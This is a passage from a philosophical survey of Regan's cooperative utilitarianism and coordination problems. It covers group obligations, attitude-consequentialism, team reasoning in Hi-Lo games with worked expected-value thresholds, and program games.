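Regan's treatment of the burden his theory imposes is less convincing. In theory, he counts only the effort of holding the required beliefs, which he calls negligible, and not the effort of discovering what they should be, which real people have to make. He says that the burden of the shortcut would surely be very small compared with the benefits of coordination, but he doesn't estimate either.

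Richard Chappell defends CU in *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, where a commenter, Neil, raised a more ordinary version of the problem. Suppose the buttons work only for a moment, and identifying other cooperators takes longer. Two cooperative utilitarians will never push in time, while two act utilitarians might. Chappell replied that CU requires only a true belief about the other person, not a long inquiry, but accepted that even forming that belief might take too long. He also thought this failure less serious than AU's, because act utilitarians can choose a worse option when a better one is open to them, whereas the way cooperative utilitarians deliberate means they never really had the better option. This is a real difference, but the two agents still get 6 where a less reflective pair might have got 10.

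### What CU adds to act utilitarianism

Sobel argues that AU and CU appear to allow each single agent exactly the same acts, so CU may have nothing to add if Whiff wants to know only which act is right. Because CU has PropAU, the two theories must agree whenever only one act is best. If several acts tie for best, CU could in principle rule some of them out. Sobel thinks it does not, but he says that CU is too complex to show this easily, and he invites doubters to construct a case in which the two theories diverge.

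If Sobel is right, CU never improves matters by requiring an act that AU forbids. Even the two selfish agents each act as they would have if they had satisfied CU. The theories differ when the agents are considered together, since both can satisfy AU with an outcome worth 10 or 6, but both can satisfy CU only with the outcome worth 10. Sobel suggests that a utilitarian God might therefore prefer CU as a law for his subjects. He leaves open whether CU's benefits would outweigh the burden of putting it into practice, and whether God's preference should matter to us.

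Regan had conceded some of this. He says that once all the facts about Whiff are fixed, Poof's act may be the same whether Poof applies CU or merely does what CU would have directed. But how Poof decides also affects what CU requires of Whiff, who has to know whether Poof is someone he can cooperate with.

Chappell likewise stresses the difference between following a theory and merely conforming to it. In *Co-operative Utilitarianism* he imagines two agents, each of whom knows only that the other satisfies the same theory. They are certain to get the outcome worth 10 if that theory is cooperative utilitarianism, but not if it is act utilitarianism.

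However, knowing that someone satisfies CU means knowing a great deal. Sobel points out that people who adhere to CU could form true but unfortunate beliefs about each other, perhaps by guessing correctly or by telling each other what they intend. Suppose Whiff and Poof both accept CU, but each correctly expects the other not to push. Neither pushes, and they get 6. On Regan's account at least one of them has misapplied the theory, so they are not a counterexample to its adaptability, but accepting CU did not prevent the worse outcome.

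The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, preferred to keep act utilitarianism's requirements on individuals unchanged and add requirements on sets of agents, much as Earl Conee had done in a 1983 review of Regan's book. On this view, if Poof does not push, it is false that Whiff ought to push, but the two of them together still ought to push. Chappell objected that individuals, not sets, make decisions, so it is unclear what force an "ought" addressed to a set would have.

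## Treating the group as the chooser: group obligations and team reasoning

Conee's proposal applies act utilitarianism's standard to every group of individuals, even groups with no way of making decisions. It counts these groups as agents, instead of requiring more of each agent than an act, as Regan does. Sobel points out that counting groups as agents makes it much easier to combine PropAU with PropCOP. If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, the pair has failed to do what the theory requires of it, so the outcome worth 6 is no longer one in which every agent satisfies the theory.

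All groups can always meet their requirements at the same time. When all the agents together produce the best result they can, every smaller group has also done its duty, for the same reason that every individual then satisfies AU.

Derek Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, made a similar suggestion while defending act consequentialism, which here is equivalent to Regan's AU. Poof's behaviour is part of Whiff's circumstances when Whiff asks what he should do, but it is not part of the pair's circumstances when they ask what they should do. They therefore act wrongly together if they settle for 6. Parfit thought that adding this one claim to AU would achieve as much as the second half of Regan's book.

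Parfit denies that it is contradictory to say that each acts rightly but they act wrongly. Whether a group can differ from its members in this way depends on the property. If each of us is old, we cannot together be young, but we may together be strong although each of us is weak. Saying that the pair acts wrongly also does not imply that it deserves blame. Only individuals can deserve blame, and a claim about objective rightness does not imply that anyone does.

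This leaves open who is supposed to act on the pair's duty. Parfit thinks nobody needs to, because people should not aim at objective rightness. In his example, floodwater is rising around some miners, and the rescuers must close one of three gates before they can find out which of two shafts the men are in. Closing the first gate saves ten men if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B, and closing the second does the reverse. Closing the third saves nine either way. If the shafts are equally likely, the rescuers ought to close the third gate, even though they know that closing one of the others would be objectively better.

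Subjective rightness, which depends on what the agent has reason to believe, should guide decisions, and only individuals make decisions. Each agent should therefore predict what the other will do. Parfit thinks this is easy in Regan's case because the best outcome is the obvious one to coordinate on, so each agent should expect the other to push and should push too.

Parfit admits that this can fail. A credible joker might have told each agent that the other would not push, and they would then get 6. Parfit blames the joker rather than the theory, and argues that no other theory would do better on the whole in coordination problems. This reply doesn't refute Regan's result, which concerns what AU guarantees when people satisfy it. Parfit and Regan disagree about whether a theory needs to guarantee the best outcome when everyone satisfies it. Baum (2025), a doctoral thesis on act-consequentialism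 and collective action, describes a view on which the core function of morality is to coordinate what people do together. Someone who holds that view has more reason than Parfit to mind that both agents can satisfy AU and get 6.

### Partners and forces of nature

In *Consequentialism and Coordination Problems* (2013), Douglas Portmore assigns duties to individuals rather than groups, but extends those duties to attitudes as well as actions. He asks when an agent should treat another person as a partner, and when as a force of nature, like a hurricane whose path the agent can predict but not change.

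Treating everything else as a force of nature can be a mistake even when only one person is involved. Portmore imagines a driver stuck behind a slow truck who will lose his job unless he accelerates and changes lanes. The driver is so frustrated that he intends to accelerate straight into the truck. If he takes it as given that his hands will not turn the wheel, he should conclude that he ought not to accelerate. But his hands will do whatever he intends, so he ought to form the intention to change lanes and then accelerate. Treating everyone as a partner can also be a mistake. An agent who pushes when the other certainly won't is like someone who evacuates by a route that is safe only if the hurricane takes a path it won't take. According to Portmore, the right approach depends on whether the agent has any control over the other behaviour.

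Portmore then gives Regan's payoffs to two agents called Coop and Uncoop. Members of their species have a "C" on their foreheads whenever they want everyone to cooperate. Coop will push if and only if he knows that Uncoop wants to cooperate. Uncoop does not want to, so neither pushes, and both satisfy AU. Portmore argues that Uncoop has decisive reason to want the best outcome. If he did want it, a "C" would appear and Coop would push, so the outcome would be worth 10 if Uncoop pushed and 0 if he didn't. Portmore concludes that Uncoop ought to have the desire and push.

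Portmore calls this theory attitude-consequentialism. It holds that an agent's fundamental duty is to have the attitudes he has decisive reason to have, and none that he lacks sufficient reason to have. He ought to do an act if and only if he would do it given a permissible set of attitudes. Unlike CU, the theory does not require attitudes the agent cannot form. Portmore objects that CU would require true beliefs about the best pattern of behaviour even from an infant who can push a button but lacks the concepts to think about patterns.

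This example depends largely on the letters on the foreheads, which give Uncoop a way to influence Coop. Regan's description of Whiff and Poof rules out such influence. If neither agent is going to push, whatever the other wants, then pushing still produces 0. Under Portmore's theory, both agents may then settle for 6 even if both have the right desires.

### Why best replies do not settle the matter

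Blomberg and Petersson, in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, argue that groups can have duties that their members can act on. In their example, two neighbours, Agnetha and Benny, approach a burning building from opposite sides. One child is in the first room and two are in the second. The neighbours can rescue someone only if they both go to the same room, and they cannot communicate. Blomberg and Petersson think it makes sense to tell the pair that they must save the two children. This holds even if the pair is not an agent in its own right, as long as each neighbour can see the situation from the pair's point of view and ask, "What ought we to do?"

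On Blomberg and Petersson's account, the pair's duty does not imply that either neighbour has an individual duty to contribute. Their account is therefore weaker than Anne Schwenkenbecher's, which holds that each member must have a duty to reason from the group's point of view. Stephanie Collins denies that people without a shared decision procedure can have a duty together. Blomberg and Petersson are wary of extending their view to cases like citizens overthrowing a dictator, where people may not know who else is involved or what their own part would be.

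They argue that Agnetha cannot settle what to do by asking only what *she* ought to do, because she is in a Hi-Lo game, where two players with the same interests do best if they both choose High, second best if they both choose Low, and worst if they fail to match. Whiff and Poof are also in a Hi-Lo game, where pushing is High and not pushing is Low. Both ways of matching are Nash equilibria, meaning no player could do better by changing only his own choice. If we take the value of the outcome as each agent's payoff, everyone satisfies AU exactly when their choices form a Nash equilibrium.

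Standard game theory asks each player for a best reply to what he expects the others to do. Gold and Sugden (2007) explain in *Theories of Team Agency* that this does not yield a choice in Hi-Lo, even if the players are perfectly rational and know that about each other. Whiff should push if he expects Poof to push, but Poof has reason to push only if he expects Whiff to, and so on without end. The same reasoning equally supports not pushing. Both agents prefer the outcome worth 10 to the one worth 6, but this does not help because neither can choose between those outcomes on his own.

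Several repairs have failed to satisfy game theorists. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten simply added a principle that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. Harsanyi and Selten regarded this as a stopgap, and Harsanyi later gave it up, according to Gold and Colman's *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (2018). Treating the other player's options as equally likely does not work either, because players who can follow each other's calculations will stop regarding them as equally likely.

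Parfit's appeal to the obvious meeting place faces a similar objection. Gold and Colman argue that a combination of acts can stand out without giving anyone a reason to do his part in it. Blomberg and Petersson add that Low also stands out, as the worse of the two equilibria. Parfit can accept this, because he needs only good evidence about what people like Poof tend to do. The objection is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to show that perfectly rational players would push.

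### Asking what we should do

Theories of team reasoning change the question each player asks. In the simplest version that Gold and Sugden set out, Whiff reasons as follows.

1. Poof and I each think of the two of us as a single unit that acts together.
2. Each of us wants the best result for that unit.
3. The best result comes from our both pushing, and from nothing else.
4. So I should push.

The first three points must be common knowledge, meaning that each agent knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. But Whiff does not need to predict Poof's choice to reach his conclusion. He selects the best combination of acts and derives his own act from it. If the unit has only one member, this is ordinary individual reasoning.

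Caring about the other player does not solve the coordination problem. Gold and Colman consider players who give some weight to their own payoff and the rest to the other's. In Hi-Lo the two payoffs are always equal, so every such weighting leaves the payoff table unchanged. Petersson (2016), in *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality*, makes the same point in terms from the game theorist Michael Bacharach. A "team benefactor" asks what he should do for the group, while a "team reasoner" asks what the group should do. Whiff and Poof were both team benefactors, and this did not prevent the outcome worth 6.

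Gold and Sugden count Regan among the first to propose something like team reasoning. They classify his cooperative utilitarianism (CU) as a "restricted" form of team reasoning, in which the members of a team know who is not on the team.

The two main theories came later, from Bacharach and the economist Robert Sugden. Bacharach thought that whether someone sees a problem as "ours" or "mine" is a matter of psychology, like whether they see a drawing as a duck or a rabbit. He expected people normally to take the "we" view in Hi-Lo games, but to take it less reliably in the Prisoner's Dilemma because they may notice the chance of a double-cross. Sugden holds that people choose whether to reason as a team. Gold and Sugden compare this choice to ratifying a treaty that takes effect only when enough countries have ratified it. A person can commit to team reasoning, but the commitment requires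 no action from him until he has reason to believe that the others have made it too.

This difference matters when one player reasons as a team member and the other does not. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Gold and Colman use, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If the team's aim is the highest total, Bacharach's team reasoner cooperates even with someone who is sure to defect, because a total of 5 is better than 2, even though he gets nothing himself. Sugden's team reasoner would not cooperate, because Sugden thinks of team reasoning as serving mutual benefit.

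Sugden's more recent work moves further from Bacharach's. It lets a convention count as a solution as long as everyone does better than he could guarantee for himself, even if something else would be better for all. Gold and Colman note that both players choosing Low can then be a team-reasoning solution to Hi-Lo. In Whiff and Poof, this version would no longer rule out the outcome worth 6.

### When the other may not be on the team

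Bacharach also considered players who are unsure whether the others are reasoning as a team. Suppose that Whiff and Poof each reason as a team with probability *w*, independently of one another, and otherwise do not push. That they otherwise do not push is an extra assumption, since individual reasoning alone does not settle what to do in Hi-Lo. The assumption fits agents who have a selfish reason not to push.

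The team now has to choose a plan for whichever of the two turn out to be members. If the plan is that members push, both push with probability *w*², which yields 10, and neither pushes with probability (1 − *w*)², which yields 6. Otherwise exactly one pushes, which yields 0. The formula that Gold and Sugden give for this kind of case therefore comes to

10*w*² + 6(1 − *w*)².

If the plan is for members not to push, the result is always 6. If the plan is for only Whiff to push when he is a member, the expected value is 6(1 − *w*), which is never more than 6. So the team should have its members push only if 10*w*² + 6(1 − *w*)² is more than 6. This simplifies to 16*w*² > 12*w*, so *w* must be greater than 3/4.

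That threshold is twice the 3/8 at which a single agent should push, because the single agent takes the chance of the other's pushing as given, whereas the team could instead choose a plan that is certain to yield 6. The formula also evaluates the plan before anyone knows who is on the team. Once Whiff is reasoning as a member, he might count only the cases in which he is one, compare 10*w* with 6, and favour the plan whenever *w* is above 3/5. The threshold of 3/4 is stricter because the formula also includes the cases in which Whiff is not a member and Poof pushes alone.

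Sugden's version is more cautious still. Gold and Colman suggest that, because it requires assurance, players will not reason as a team unless *w* is 1. If *w* is 0.9, members of Bacharach's team would push, while Sugden's agents would have no team plan to follow.

Cooperative utilitarianism avoids the gamble by requiring each agent to identify the actual cooperators correctly. Suppose each agent is a cooperator with probability *w*, and cooperators always recognize one another. They push only when both agents are cooperators, so the expected value is 10*w*² + 6(1 − *w*²), or 6 + 4*w*².

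| Chance that each is on the team (*w*) | Members push without knowing who else is a member | Members never push | Members push only if they recognize each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 6 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 6 | 8.25 |
| 0.9 | 8.16 | 6 | 9.24 |

The values in the last column are never lower than those in the others, but they assume the correct beliefs that CU demands. Bacharach's team reasoners need to know only how likely the other is to be a member. When *w* is 0.5, cooperators who recognize each other get one unit more than the 6 they could get otherwise. If finding out who is a cooperator loses them more than that unit, they would do better to settle for 6.

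### What people do in experiments

Gold and Sugden report that the overwhelming majority of people choose High in Hi-Lo experiments where the two options have neutral labels, so that only the payoffs distinguish them. In experiments where people play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, anonymously and for money, typically between 40 and 50 per cent cooperate. Bacharach would expect this pattern if Hi-Lo prompts the "we" view more reliably than the Prisoner's Dilemma does.

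However, other theories also predict that people will choose High. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, people differ in how many steps ahead they think. Someone who thinks one step ahead assumes that the other player chooses at random, and so picks High for its better expected payoff. Someone who thinks two steps ahead expects this and picks High too. According to social projection theory, people expect others to choose as they do, which also favours High. Gold and Colman say that experiments support team reasoning and some of its rivals. Nearly everyone chooses High, so people can solve the problem, but this doesn't show that they solve it by reasoning as a team.

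### Why reason as a team?

Even if team reasoning leads Whiff to push, he may ask why he should reason that way. Gold notes in *Team Reasoning* that neither Bacharach nor Sugden thinks a person can choose team reasoning because it best serves his goals. Both hold that goals belong to some agent, whether a person or a team, so nobody can use goals to decide which agent to be.

The philosopher Susan Hurley disagreed. She argued that a person can see that a group he belongs to would bring about results he prefers to any he could achieve alone. But Whiff gains nothing by joining a team that Poof does not join. They get 10 if both reason as a team, 0 if only one does, and 6 if neither does and neither pushes. So Whiff's choice of how to reason has the same structure as his choice of whether to push the button.

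Gold and Sugden reply that individual reasoning also takes an agent for granted, as does any reasoning about how to achieve a goal. Standard game theory assumes without argument that the agent is a single person. Gold and Colman extend the reply by dividing a person into a series of selves at different times, each with its own preferences. Most people think that someone planning his life should consider the whole of it, although the self at each moment makes that moment's decisions. Being the one who decides therefore does not show that one's own point of view should prevail.

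This puts the two kinds of reasoning on an equal footing, but does not give Whiff a reason to prefer the team's. Gold and Colman think such a reason is more likely to come from morality than from rationality. That would suit Regan, who offers CU as a moral theory and already assumes that the agents should aim at the best result for everyone. But Parfit shares that aim and still concludes that each agent should decide for himself in light of what the other is likely to do. So a utilitarian goal does not by itself settle whether an agent should pursue it as an individual or as a member of a group.

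### Ties and readable programs

Team reasoning in its simplest form needs a single best combination of acts. If two combinations tie for best, it selects neither, and the players have to rely on cues or settle for a lower but safer payoff, as Regan advised.

In a program game, by contrast, neither player has to guess how the other will decide. Each hands in a computer program that chooses for him, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. Suppose Whiff and Poof can each hand in a program that always pushes, one that never pushes, or one that pushes only if the other program is an exact copy of itself. If both hand in the copy-checking program, both push and the result is 10. If one hands in the copy-checking program and the other hands in the program that never pushes, neither pushes and the result is 6. Whiff does at least as well with the copy-checking program as with the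 one that never pushes, whichever of the three Poof hands in.

The comparison with CU is only an analogy and is not Regan's own. His cooperators also act on what they know about each other, but they have to form correct beliefs about another person's willingness without reading his mind. The copy-checking program tests a partner much more crudely than CU does. It does not push when the other program always pushes, which yields 0 instead of 10, and it fails to recognize a program that follows the same rule in differently written code.
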